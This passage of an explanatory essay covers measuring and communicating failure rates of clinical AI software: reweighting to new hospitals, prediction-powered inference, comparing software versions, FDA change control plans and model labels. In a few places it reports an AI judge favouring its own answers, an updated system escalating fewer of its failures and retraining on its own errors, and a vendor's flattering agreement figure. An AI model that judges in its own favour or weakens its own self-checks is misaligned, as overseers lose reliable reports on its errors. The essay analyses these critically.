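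When patients differ in many ways at once, the analyst fits a model to estimate the odds that a patient with given characteristics comes from the new hospital rather than the trial, and uses those odds as the weight. *Transporting a prediction model for use in a new target population* (2021) describes this method, which requires the characteristics of the new hospital's patients but not their diagnoses.

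The calculation assumes that patients with the same characteristics have the same chance of each outcome in both places. Steingrimsson, Robertson and Dahabreh (2023), in *Sensitivity analysis for studies transporting prediction models*, stress that nobody can test this without outcomes from the new hospital. They recommend recalculating the forecast to see how it changes as the assumption is violated to different degrees. For example, if the odds of failure at the new hospital were twice as high as assumed in both groups, its failure rate would be 5.0% instead of 2.6%. A hospital whose limit is 3% would then know that its decision depends on an untested assumption.

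A difference in disease prevalence requires another correction. If diseased patients look the same to the software everywhere, and so do healthy ones, its sensitivity and specificity stay the same, and the hospital can estimate local prevalence from the share of patients the software flags. This is a simple case of the method in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (2018). Software with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity flags 33.9% of patients when 6% have cancer, and 36.5% when 10% do. But a camera that lowered specificity from 70% to about 67% would cause the same increase with no change in prevalence.

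A hospital therefore has to know which kind of change has occurred. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024), an automatic method correctly identified changes in prevalence 85% of the time with 500 images and 95% with 1,000. When the equipment and the prevalence had both changed, it was right 77% to 100% of the time with 1,000 images, depending on the dataset. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) recommends recalibrating the software's scores and resetting its decision rule for the new prevalence if only the prevalence differs.

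### Estimates without correct answers

A hospital can also run the software on its own cases and estimate the failure rate from the confidence scores. The simplest method is to calibrate the scores on old data and then average them. In the last section's example, the recalibrated failure rates for four groups of cases were 0.5%, 1.5%, 4% and 10%. If a new hospital's 10,000 cases include 3,000 in each of the first two groups and 2,000 in each of the others, we expect 15 + 45 + 80 + 200 = 340 failures, or 3.4%, compared with 2% at the original site.

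*Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes another method, which sets a confidence threshold so that the share of old cases above it equals the software's accuracy on those cases. If the software was right in 98% of old cases, 2% of them fall below the threshold. If 5% of the new hospital's cases fall below it, the predicted failure rate is 5%. The cases below the threshold needn't be the ones that fail, since the method only matches the totals. On general image collections, its estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

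Both methods fail if the link between inputs and correct answers changes. In the earlier example of the dangerous drug combination, the inputs stayed the same, so either method, like reweighting, would still predict a failure rate of 1% after the true rate had risen to about 4%. Two hospitals could have identical inputs but different correct answers, and any method that uses only the inputs must give both the same estimate. Garg and colleagues proved that every such method depends on assumptions about what has changed.

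In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) compared predicted with actual performance on one medical task and two tasks using everyday photographs. For the medical task, they trained software on one collection of skin images and tested it on seven collections from other institutions. Across the three tasks, accuracy estimates from existing methods were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points. Calibrating each diagnosis separately reduced this error to 5.8 points, and the best version of the method reduced it to 2.9.

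Their estimates of sensitivity were much worse, with an average error of 20 points before the separate calibration and 15 points after it. These averages may not represent the skin images alone, but errors this large make the methods unsuitable for showing that autonomous software meets a 1% limit. The methods could still reveal a large drop in performance before any patient is affected.

A more promising approach alters labelled images to imitate the new setting. *Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) simulated changes of scanner and of patients' recorded sex in chest X-rays, and compared the resulting changes in performance with real ones. The correlation was 0.93, against 0.30 for the best older method. Even with a high correlation, the predicted drop in performance may be the wrong size. The effects of changes in the patients were also harder to predict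 than those of changes of scanner, and the developer has to know how the new hospital will differ.

### Prediction-powered inference

Correct answers for a small number of local cases can fix the main weakness of these estimates. In prediction-powered inference, a cheap judge, such as a language model, scores every case. Experts then grade a random sample, and the average difference between their grades and the judge's is used to correct the judge's average score. Angelopoulos, Bates and three colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing literature that applies it to evaluating AI.

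Let *y* be 1 if experts find a failure and 0 if they don't, and let *f* be the judge's verdict on the same scale. The estimated failure rate is:

average of *f* over *N* cases graded only by the judge + average of (*y* − *f*) over *n* cases graded by both

Suppose an AI judge grades 10,000 clinical notes and marks 5% as unsafe. Experts and the judge both grade another 500 notes, drawn at random from the same month. They agree that 18 are unsafe, but the judge also marks 6 safe notes as unsafe and misses 2 unsafe ones. The correction is (2 − 6)/500, or −0.8 percentage points, which lowers the estimated unsafe rate from 5% to 4.2%.

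The 95% confidence interval is 3.0% to 5.4%. The experts' grades alone would give 4.0%, with an interval of 2.3% to 5.7%. Without the judge, the same precision would require about 1,050 expert grades instead of 500. Even a badly biased judge doesn't bias the result, because the correction removes its average error. But the experts' grades have to be right, and the notes they grade have to come from the same hospital and period as the other notes.

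Whether the judge saves any expert grading depends on the variances. It does so if:

Var(*y* − *f*)/*n* + Var(*f*)/*N* < Var(*y*)/*n*

When *N* is large, this means the judge's errors must vary less than the correct answers do. For rare failures with yes-or-no grades, the judge has to disagree with the experts less often than the software fails. In the example, the judge disagreed on 1.6% of notes and 4% were unsafe, so it helped. If only 1% of notes were unsafe, using the judge this way would make the estimate less precise than using the experts' grades alone, even if it still agreed with the experts on 98.4% of notes.

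A later version of the method, PPI++, reduces this problem by multiplying the judge's scores by a factor chosen from the data. If the judge is uninformative, the factor is close to zero and the estimate relies on the experts' grades. When there are many judge scores, fewer expert grades are needed, and the reduction is roughly the square of the correlation between the judge's scores and the experts' grades: about 64% for a correlation of 0.8 and about 9% for a correlation of 0.3.

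Language models vary greatly in how well they judge clinical answers. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), language models and specialists compared the same pairs of answers to clinicians' questions. The models usually chose the same best AI tool as the specialists but ranked the other tools differently. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, and its rankings correlated negatively with the specialists' (−0.2).

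*Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that a small judge performed better on a diagnostic benchmark after being tuned on 93 responses that physicians had scored. A hospital that tunes its own judge this way needs expert grades from other cases for the correction, because the judge will probably make fewer errors on the cases it learned from.

### Before switching the system on

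A hospital can combine these methods in three steps. The example uses software that must catch at least 85% of cancers.

1. **Forecast.** The hospital asks the developer for the number of cases and failures at each earlier site, with the same version and threshold. It adjusts the results to its own patients and calculates a prediction interval. Suppose this gives the earlier forecast of 90%, with an interval of 77% to 96% and an 18% chance that sensitivity is below the limit.
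2. **Local silent trial.** The hospital runs the software silently on its own patients. If it adjusts the threshold, it tests the new one on fresh patients. Suppose the software catches 82 of 100 cancers. If 6% of referrals have cancer, finding 100 means establishing the right answer for about 1,700 patients.
3. **Updated forecast.** The hospital averages the forecast and the local result on the log-odds scale, weighting each by 1 divided by its variance. The forecast is 2.20 with a variance of 0.25, so its weight is 4. The local result is 1.52 with a variance of 1/82 + 1/18, or 0.068, so its weight is about 14.8. The average is 1.66, a sensitivity of 84%.

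The next table shows how the forecast changes with the size of the silent trial.

| Cancers in silent trial | Caught | Local result alone (95% interval) | Updated forecast (95% interval) | Chance that sensitivity is below 85% |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | – | – | 90% (77% to 96%) | 18% |
| 50 | 41 | 82% (69% to 90%) | 85% (76% to 91%) | 47% |
| 100 | 82 | 82% (73% to 88%) | 84% (77% to 89%) | 62% |
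| 500 | 410 | 82% (78% to 85%) | 83% (79% to 85%) | 95% |

After 100 cancers, the software is more likely than not to be below the limit, so the hospital shouldn't switch it on without a second read. The results from other sites still make the interval narrower than local data alone would. These figures are calculated as if the average and the spread between sites were known. Higgins and colleagues favour a Bayesian analysis for prediction because it allows for uncertainty in both, although the result can be sensitive to the choice of prior.

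If the local result falls far outside the original prediction interval, the hospital should look for the cause instead of averaging the result with those from other hospitals. If the software had caught only 60 of the 100 cancers, the formula would have raised the estimate to 66% by including data from hospitals that this one evidently doesn't resemble. The cause might be a camera setting that staff can correct, in which case the silent trial has to start again.

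The updated forecast applies to the months of the silent trial. To forecast the following year, the hospital should add the year-to-year variance observed at earlier sites. If the standard deviation between years is 0.2 in log-odds, the interval after 100 cancers widens from 77%–89% to 74%–91%.

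## How much old evidence counts after an update

A trial tests one version of a system, and that version may be out of use a month later. The developer may retrain the model or reword the instructions it gives to a language model. A hospital may upgrade its scanner software, or another company may replace the language model the product runs on. *AEGIS* reports that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 machine-learning devices by June 2026, and that manufacturers generally lock them after authorisation. Even when the software is locked, changes around it can affect its results. The mammography upgrade described earlier tripled the share of examinations flagged, although the AI itself had not changed.

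Evidence about one version of a system may not apply to the next, but an update may change only a few of the system's answers. A hospital that discarded all its evidence after every update might never collect 3,000 cases on any version. How much the old evidence should count depends on how much the update changed.

### Two versions, the same cases

The most efficient way to find out is to run both versions on the same cases. The table shows an invented comparison.

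| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Old version right | 2,945 | 25 | 2,970 |
| Old version wrong | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Total | 2,955 | 45 | 3,000 |

The failure rate rose from 1% to 1.5%. Only the 35 cases that one version got right and the other got wrong are evidence about the difference. The new version failed 25 of these and the old version failed 10. If the update had no effect on average, each of these cases would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of a split at least this uneven would be 1.7% by McNemar's test, so the new version is probably worse. If the hospital had tested each version on a separate set of 3,000 cases and found the same two failure rates, that chance would have been about 8%, which is much weaker evidence.

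An update can cause new failures without raising the overall failure rate. If the update had corrected 25 old failures as well as causing 25 new ones, the rate would not have changed and McNemar's test would have found no difference between the versions. But 25 patients would now get a wrong answer where the old version gave the right one. If all 25 were among 250 patients with darker skin, the software would now fail for at least 10% of that group. The new failures might also be more serious than the corrected ones, such as missed melanomas in place of false alarms. Clinicians who had learned where the old version tended to fail would not know to look for the new failures. An expert should therefore examine every case that went from right to wrong, and the hospital should set a separate limit on new severe failures.

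This comparison needs little expert time. Where both versions give the same answer, they are either both right or both wrong, so experts have to establish the correct answer only where the versions differ. If they differ on 1% of 30,000 stored scans, reviewing those 300 scans at five minutes each takes 25 hours, compared with 2,500 for the whole set. A language model's answers can vary from one run to the next, so its developer should first run the old version twice. If those two runs differ in 0.8% of cases, a 1% difference between the old and new versions may be mostly ordinary variation.

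### A real update

Fibresolve is software that reads chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis (IPF), a disease that scars the lungs. The first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and falls back on the first version if the lung capacity measurement is missing. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026), a study by the software's maker, tested both versions on the same 300 patients.

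The first version identified 34 of the 83 patients with IPF and correctly ruled it out in 188 of the 217 without it. The second identified 37 and correctly ruled it out in 191. The two versions disagreed on 10 patients, so the second must have corrected 8 errors and made 2 new ones. The published confidence intervals imply that one of the new errors was missing a patient with IPF whom the first version had identified.

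The paper reports a McNemar p-value of 1.00, which seems to compare how often each version answered "IPF" (63 times for both) rather than how often it was right. Comparing right answers gives a p-value of about 0.11, so the improvement could be due to chance. The data provide stronger evidence against a large decline. The second version got 2 of the 222 patients the first version got right wrong, which puts an upper bound of 2.8% on the rate of such new errors. For the 34 patients with IPF whom the first version identified, the upper bound is 13%.

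The test also had a generous margin, allowing sensitivity to fall by up to 10 percentage points. Since the first version's sensitivity was only 41%, the second could have detected almost a quarter fewer patients and still passed. Sensitivity rose slightly overall, but not among patients whose lung capacity was still good, the group in which the software was weakest. Both versions found only 11.8% of the patients with the disease in that group.

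### Discounting the old cases

A power prior lets an assessor count each old case as a fraction of a new one. If the old version had no failures in 3,000 cases, the probability of that result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰ for a failure rate *p*. The method raises this probability to a power between 0 and 1, called the weight. With a weight of 0.3 it becomes (1 − *p*)⁹⁰⁰, the same as for 900 cases with no failures, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.33%.

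The next table shows how many fresh cases without a failure would bring the bound back to 0.1%. The last column gives the chance that a new version with twice that failure rate would pass.

| Weight | Old cases count as | Upper bound from old cases | Fresh clean cases needed | Chance that a version failing 0.2% of the time passes |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 3,000 | 0.10% | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 2,700 | 0.11% | 295 | 55% |
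| 0.5 | 1,500 | 0.20% | 1,495 | 5% |
| 0.3 | 900 | 0.33% | 2,095 | 1.5% |
| 0 | 0 | none | 2,995 | 0.2% |

A developer saves a lot of testing with a high weight, so it shouldn't choose the weight alone. A regulator or an independent statistician should set it before the new version's results are known. The best basis is a record of how much earlier updates to the same product changed its failure rate. If *τ* is the standard deviation of those changes on a logarithmic scale, and the old data contain *k* failures, a reasonable weight is roughly:

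1/(1 + *kτ*²)

Suppose the old version failed 10 times and *τ* is 0.5, so about two-thirds of updates changed the failure rate by a factor of less than 1.65 in either direction. The weight is then 1/(1 + 10 × 0.25), or 0.29. With 100 failures it would be 0.04, because knowing the old version's failure rate more precisely doesn't reduce uncertainty about what the update did.

The formula always gives a weight of 1 after a run without failures, so it is no help in that case. It also needs a record of many similar updates, which few developers are likely to have. The updates must be similar because the effect of retraining on more scans from the same hospitals is weak evidence of the effect of replacing the whole language model. Without such a record, the weight is a judgement, like the prior beliefs discussed earlier, and the assessor should show how the result changes with different weights.

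Comparing versions on stored cases can avoid the need to choose a weight for the old evidence. The new version's failure rate can't exceed the old version's rate plus the rate at which the new version fails on cases the old one handled correctly. If the old version had no failures in 3,000 cases, and experts find no such new failures when both versions run on 30,000 stored cases, the new version's failure rate is below about 0.14% with 95% confidence. This bound is much lower than 0.33%, but it holds only if the stored cases resemble those in current use. Some fresh evidence is still needed, because stored cases can't show whether clinicians or patients will respond differently to the new version.

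### Approving changes in advance

In the United States, a manufacturer must usually make a new submission to the FDA before changing a device in a way that could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness. With a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer can get specific future changes approved when the FDA authorises the device. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that the plan include a description of each change, a protocol for making and testing it, and an assessment of the benefits and risks, including the combined effect of all the changes.

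The protocol states what data the manufacturer will collect, how it will retrain the model, which results the new version must achieve and how users will learn of the change. The manufacturer must keep the test data separate from the training data. It compares each new version with both the original and the latest one, to guard against the gradual decline in performance that a series of non-inferiority tests can allow. The FDA also asks manufacturers that plan to reuse test data how they will limit what they learn from earlier results. This matters for Fibresolve because both versions were tested on the same 300 patients.

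If a new version misses its targets, the manufacturer must record the failure and must not release the change. The manufacturer may repeat the test if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, but the number of repeats needs a limit, as with the gates in Utah.

The FDA's hypothetical examples show where a plan stops:

| Device | Change allowed under the plan | Change that needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
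| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms, with sensitivity within a set margin | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Skin-lesion software for primary care | Adding smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum standard | Using a thermal camera, or giving the software directly to patients |
| Ventilator software | Retraining for patients on whom data were scarce | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard from the one in the plan |

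Greater autonomy would probably need a new submission too. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* says that a plan does not give software unrestricted permission to learn by itself, take on new uses or replace its model. The FDA will consider plans for automatic updates but recommends that manufacturers discuss them with it first. The agency asks only whether the manufacturer will have criteria for returning to an earlier version, but a hospital should insist on such criteria for autonomous software.

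The FDA finalised this guidance in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. The guidance isn't binding, but a manufacturer that departs from an authorised plan can break the law. *Self-evaluative reliability* (Dinc and Ardic, 2026) says that plans are becoming more prominent but public reporting of them is inconsistent. This inconsistency makes it harder for a hospital to learn which changes to expect. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* notes that the FDA wants public summaries to list the planned changes, the tests and the required results.

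Other countries have different rules for updates. China requires manufacturers to lock algorithms after release and get approval for updates, according to Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A decade of review in global regulation and research*. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification unless the provider defined the change in advance, but it doesn't specify how detailed that definition must be (*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act*). A proposed reform would add similar plans to EU device law. One drawback, according to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, is that the plans would cover only changes manufacturers can foresee when they apply, and for innovative products they often can't foresee them. That restriction is inconvenient, but a change has to be described before anyone can write a convincing test for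 it.

### What the AI Airlock found

The AI Airlock is a programme in which the MHRA, the British regulator, works with developers to find out how well existing rules suit AI. The second phase ran from April 2025 to March 2026 with seven products, four of which took part only in simulations. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) concludes that change plans work best when they are tied to monitoring, so that whether a planned change goes ahead depends on results from real use.

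The clearest example was Safe Summarisation, an NHS England tool that writes discharge summaries. Its plan covers changes to the prompt, the reference data, the underlying language model and the monitoring itself. The measures that staff track in routine use, such as the rate of invented statements and the completeness of the summaries, are also the tests for each change. The plan blocks any new version that misses a threshold. AI judges alone were not enough, so clinicians had to calibrate the automated scores.

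The MHRA also found that the type of technical change doesn't determine how risky it is. Replacing a language model could be a minor change if the new one came from the same family, or a major one if it reasoned differently. DeepX AI, which sorts skin lesions by urgency, explored whether a plan could cover gradual reductions in clinicians' checks. Removing a check might not change the code, so a comparison of versions could show no differences even though more of the software's errors would reach patients.

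Developers can also miss changes that come from another company. Participants warned that a language model from another company can alter a product's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace to a particular update. A developer could detect such changes by running a fixed set of cases every week and investigating when more answers change than usual.

Designing monitoring from the outset means writing down, before release, which assumptions the tests relied on and how staff will check each one. This matters because real use can differ from the tests, as it did for TORTUS, a tool that writes notes from consultations. A safeguard meant to stop users from manipulating the software into going beyond its purpose worked well in simulated attacks but had no significant effect in real use, because real users weren't attacking the software. The MHRA also reports that content beyond the tool's purpose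 appeared in about 39% of real notes without safeguards and 20% with them. These results are hard to reconcile unless the second comparison includes other safeguards.

The MHRA suggests tracking how long clinicians spend on each output and how much they edit it, to detect growing over-reliance on a product. These measures are ambiguous, like the acceptance rates described earlier, because a short review may only mean the output was good.

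The Airlock's findings are more useful for designing change plans than for proving that the plans protect patients, because the developers explored their own products and much of the evidence came from workshops. When the tests took place, British law did not formally provide for change plans. Draft regulations published in 2026 would do so, but only for products that an Approved Body, an organisation that certifies devices, has to assess.

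### Software that judges itself

Some systems help to monitor themselves by flagging uncertain answers or checking their own notes for inconsistencies. Dinc and Ardic argued in October 2026 that developers should validate these self-checks separately, and again after any update that could affect them. Otherwise, a system that adapts could damage its own ability to detect that it had become worse.

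An update can improve accuracy and still leave more failures unchecked. In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the software failed in 200 and escalated 140 of those, so no clinician saw the other 60. Suppose a new version fails in 150 cases but escalates only 60 of them. The failure rate has fallen by a quarter, but 90 failures now go unchecked. If the system then retrains on its own confident answers as though they were correct, those 90 errors become part of its training data, and the next version may be even more confident in them.

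Dinc and Ardic acknowledge that there is little direct evidence that adapting a model corrupts its self-judgement. In one study they cite, three language models judged whether the reasoning in 1,000 hospital cases was coherent. Agreement between them was only 0.09 to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. But those models were judging another system's work, and in a study of clinical summaries an AI judge agreed much more closely with the reference ratings. Neither study tests the effect of adapting a model, so the corruption of self-judgement remains a hypothesis. Retesting would be justified even without it, as long as an update changes accuracy and self-judgement by different amounts.

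Dinc and Ardic also argue, correctly, that the FDA's guidance doesn't explicitly require this validation. But the guidance does ask manufacturers to show that a new version still meets any specification the change might affect. If the specifications included the share of failures the software must escalate, the manufacturer would therefore have to retest it, though a manufacturer can leave it out of the specifications.

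Retesting the self-check after an update requires expert-graded outputs from both versions of the software. Running the updated check on the old outputs shows whether the check itself has changed, and running it on the new ones shows whether it catches the failures that the software makes now. Detecting a fall from 70% to 50% in the share of failures escalated takes about 40 failures. If the software fails 2% of the time, experts have to grade about 2,000 randomly chosen cases to find that many. Until they have done so, the decision to keep or reverse the update should rest on their audit rather than on the self-check.

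## Telling clinicians and patients how often the system fails

If an audit finds 3 failures in 1,000 cases, people need different information about that result depending on what they have to decide.

- **A hospital buyer** needs the counts behind each rate, separated by site, software version and severity, to forecast how the system will perform locally. The buyer also needs to know what the developer has found since release.
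- **A clinician facing one output** needs to know how often outputs like it are wrong. The invented system described earlier failed in 2% of cases overall but in 10% of those with the worst scores. For a clinician looking at one of those cases, 2% is the wrong number.
- **A patient whose case nobody will check** needs to know that nobody will check it, how often the software is wrong for similar people, what an error could lead to, and how to see a clinician instead.

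### One result, several statements

A good statement for the buyer is: "Reviewers checked 1,000 patients that version 4.2 sent home from our clinics between March and October 2026. About 3 in 1,000 had a missed cancer. The true rate could be as high as 9 in 1,000."

The 9 is the rounded upper limit of the usual two-sided 95% confidence interval, which runs from 0.6 to 8.7 in 1,000. The one-sided bound used for most of the earlier calculations would give 8. Either is reasonable, but a hospital that switches between them could make a result look better or worse than the last one.

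The table lists some worse ways to report the same kind of result.

| Statement | Problem |
|---|---|
| "99.7% accurate" | It looks almost the same as 99.1%, which means three times as many failures |
| "Fails in 0.3% of cases" | Without the number of cases, nobody can tell how uncertain it is: the upper limit is 8.7 in 1,000 for 3 failures in 1,000 cases, but 4.3 for 30 in 10,000 |
| "Very rarely wrong" | One reader may take this to mean 1 in 100 and another 1 in 100,000 |
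| "Half as many errors as the last version" | The rate could have fallen from 6 in 1,000 to 3, or from 600 to 300 |
| "No serious harm reported" | It doesn't show how many patients anyone followed up, or for how long |

"99.7% accurate" also hides who bears the failures. In the earlier example of 1,000 referrals, three failures meant missing one cancer in twenty.

Agreement rates cause similar confusion. When Utah announced its prescription pilot, Deseret News (2026) reported Doctronic's claim that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99% of the time. The company's proposal to the state made a similar claim about the 500 urgent-care consultations mentioned earlier, but the system's leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in only 81% of them. A mismatch isn't necessarily an error, since expert reviewers preferred Doctronic's performance in 36.1% of the mismatched cases. But readers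 who see only the 99% figure can't know that the company had a much lower one for diagnosis, a closely related task.

The proposal also reported no "clinical hallucinations" (invented medical statements) in those 500 consultations, which is compatible with a rate as high as 7 in 1,000.

### Counting people instead of percentages

Doctors often struggle to work out what a test result means for a patient. In *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences* (1998), Hoffrage and Gigerenzer gave 48 doctors four diagnostic problems, some with percentages and others with natural frequencies, which are counts of people, such as "of 600 people with cancer, the test finds 570". The doctors reached the right answer 10% of the time with percentages and 46% with natural frequencies. Because they still got more than half of the problems wrong with natural frequencies, a label should state what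 a result means for the patient instead of leaving doctors to calculate it.

The calculation has to use local prevalence. The next table shows this calculation for software with 95% sensitivity and 70% specificity, used on 10,000 patients in each of three settings.

| Patients with cancer | Flagged, with cancer | Flagged, without cancer | Cleared, with cancer | Chance of cancer if flagged | Chance of cancer if cleared |
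|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100 | 95 | 2,970 | 5 | 1 in 32 | 1 in 1,387 |
| 600 | 570 | 2,820 | 30 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 220 |
| 2,000 | 1,900 | 2,400 | 100 | 1 in 2.3 | 1 in 57 |

The software misses one cancer in twenty in every row, yet a cleared patient in the last setting is 24 times as likely to have cancer as one in the first. A developer that tested its product in general practice and printed "1 in 1,387" on the label would falsely reassure patients at a specialist clinic. (For real patients, I would also avoid changing the denominator and would write 1 in 1,000 and 18 in 1,000.)

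Experiments on public trust give hospitals little reason to leave out the range for fear that people will distrust the number. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people in total. Trust fell only slightly when the researchers stated uncertainty, and mostly when they used words instead of a numerical range. Those experiments used facts such as unemployment figures, and patients may react differently to a range for their own risk of a missed cancer.

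### Showing clinicians the software's confidence

A confidence score, an explanation or a warning is useful if it leads clinicians to rely on the software more when it is right and less when it is wrong. Many displays could make clinicians rely on it more whether it is right or wrong.

Suppose software is right in 950 of 1,000 cases. With a new display, clinicians accept 90% of its correct outputs instead of 80%, and 60% of its wrong outputs instead of 40%. They accept 95 more correct outputs and only 10 more wrong ones, so their overall accuracy may well improve. But they catch 40% of the software's errors instead of 60%, which is a serious loss if they are meant to be the safety check. Researchers have to report the two acceptance rates separately to reveal this loss.

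Fang and colleagues state in a policy brief that physicians are more likely to use an output that comes with clear confidence information, and trust a model far less without it. This greater reliance would be harmful if the software were overconfident.

*Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (Tschandl and colleagues, 2020) tested several ways of showing an AI's output to 302 clinicians classifying images of skin lesions. Their accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the AI's probability for each possible diagnosis. However, when the researchers deliberately supplied misleading probabilities, clinicians followed them and became less accurate, even if they were experts.

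Explanations have had similar effects. In *Care to Explain?* (2024), Prinster and colleagues gave 220 physicians chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. The explanations either marked the relevant part of the X-ray or compared the X-ray with typical examples of the disease.

| Physicians' accuracy | Relevant area marked | Typical examples shown |
|---|---:|---:|
| When the AI's advice was right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
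| When the AI's advice was wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

Marking the image made physicians more likely to follow correct advice but no better at rejecting wrong advice. When the advice was wrong, about three-quarters of their answers were wrong with either explanation.

In a larger experiment, Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 hospital clinicians to diagnose written cases of acute respiratory failure (*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, 2023). Some of the AI's predictions were systematically biased, for example towards a high likelihood of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. The researchers randomly assigned clinicians to see the predictions alone or with highlighted areas of the X-ray, which could reveal that the model was relying on irrelevant parts of the image.

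The standard AI improved clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 with them. The biased AI reduced it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 with them. The difference of about two points with the biased AI could be due to chance, so explanations did little or nothing to help clinicians notice the bias. This result and the dermatology experiment described earlier, in which convincing sources led physicians to drop correct answers, are fairly strong evidence against relying on explanations as a safeguard.

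People who rely on an AI more when it is more likely to be right don't always make better decisions. In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020), members of the public predicted people's incomes with an AI's help. When they were shown the AI's confidence, they followed it more when its confidence was high and less when it was low. Their final accuracy didn't improve, partly because they tended to be unsure about the same cases as the AI, so they often had no better answer when they doubted it.

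Telling users about specific weaknesses looks more promising. *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023) tested the effect of telling users which kinds of case an AI handled badly. The 225 participants classified reviews, satellite images or birds, and the descriptions helped them to correct the AI's mistakes and to rely on it where it was more accurate. None of these tasks was clinical, and a busy doctor may ignore a warning that appears on every scan.

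Given this evidence, I would show clinicians a warning only when it applies to the case in front of them and includes an instruction, such as "This patient is 9. The software has not been tested on children. Read the scan without it." If the hospital also shows a confidence level for each answer, it should use the failure rate from its own audits ("about 10 in 100 answers with this score were wrong") rather than the software's raw score. The hospital should first test the display on a random half of its clinicians, with some wrong outputs included, and keep it only if that half catches at least as many errors as the other half.

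### Existing labels and model cards

Several organisations have designed standard summaries for AI systems. The table shows their status in December 2026.

| Format | Status | Failure rates | Confidence intervals | Results since release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model card | Voluntary | Developer chooses the measures | Recommended where possible | Not required |
| Model Facts label | Voluntary | Sensitivity and predictive value in the published example | Not required | Not required |
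| Coalition for Health AI's card | Voluntary | Developer chooses the measures | Not required | Not required |
| FDA's advice on labelling | Non-binding draft | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| US rule on decision support in health records | In force until 28 December | "Validity", with no measure named | Not required | Local results, if available |

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed the model card, a short document that describes any machine-learning model's intended use and its performance in different groups. A year later, Sendak and colleagues adapted the idea for clinicians in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users with model facts labels*. Their one-page example, for a sepsis model, includes directions for use and warnings against misuse, much like a drug label. The Coalition for Health AI, an American group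 of health systems and technology companies, has a longer card aimed more at buyers.

A voluntary format lets a developer with poor results leave them out or choose a more flattering measure. For example, the developer could report how well a sepsis model ranks patients, which doesn't show how many cases the model misses at the hospital's alarm threshold.

The FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) covers what manufacturers should submit for AI devices, including labelling. It is still a draft, marked "Not for implementation", and the FDA has put the final version on its B-list of planned guidance, which is for lower priorities. The FDA reviews a manufacturer's evidence before authorising a device, but this draft doesn't require the manufacturer to put a failure rate on the label.

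The health-records rule is the only one of the five with legal force. It comes from the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the US agency that certifies electronic health record software. ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2024) sets out what developers must disclose about predictive tools they supply with certified software. The list includes the tool's purpose, its intended patients, its known risks, and its validity and fairness when tested on data from the same source as the training data, on data from elsewhere and on local data. Developers must also describe how and how often they monitor the tool.

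A developer may mark the outside and local results as unavailable, along with any evidence about patients' outcomes, so it could meet the requirement with only a single accuracy figure from the kind of data on which results tend to be best. It has to describe its monitoring process but can leave out what the monitoring found.

A rule published on 28 October removes the disclosure requirements, and the related duty to manage the tools' risks, from 28 December 2026, according to National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). The agency relied on developers' reports that most clinicians weren't engaging with the information. When it proposed the change, it also cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to the law firm Reed Smith.

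The American Hospital Association asked for the requirements to stay as they were (TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* (2026)). The California Attorney General (2026) also wrote to the agency about the proposal, comparing the disclosures to a nutrition label.

The disclosures are worth keeping even if clinicians have little interest in them, because they are more useful to the people who choose, configure and monitor the software. The lack of interest is believable, since few clinicians would stop in the middle of a consultation to read about training data. But a purchasing committee that reads the disclosures properly can protect thousands of patients, even if their doctors never read them.

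Hospitals can still demand this information. Legal 500's *ONC’s HTI-5 Final Rule Trims Health IT Certification Requirements, Charts FHIR-forward Course* (2026) expects many of the removed capabilities to depend on contracts and the market, and advises providers to review their agreements. A contract could require the developer to supply:

- the number of cases and failures at every site, for each version and grade of severity
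- the results of every audit since release, including those that found nothing
- notice of any change to the software, with a comparison of the old and new versions.

A large hospital chain can probably get these terms. A rural clinic has much less bargaining power, so it would lose the most if the common minimum ended.

### What patients learn in Utah

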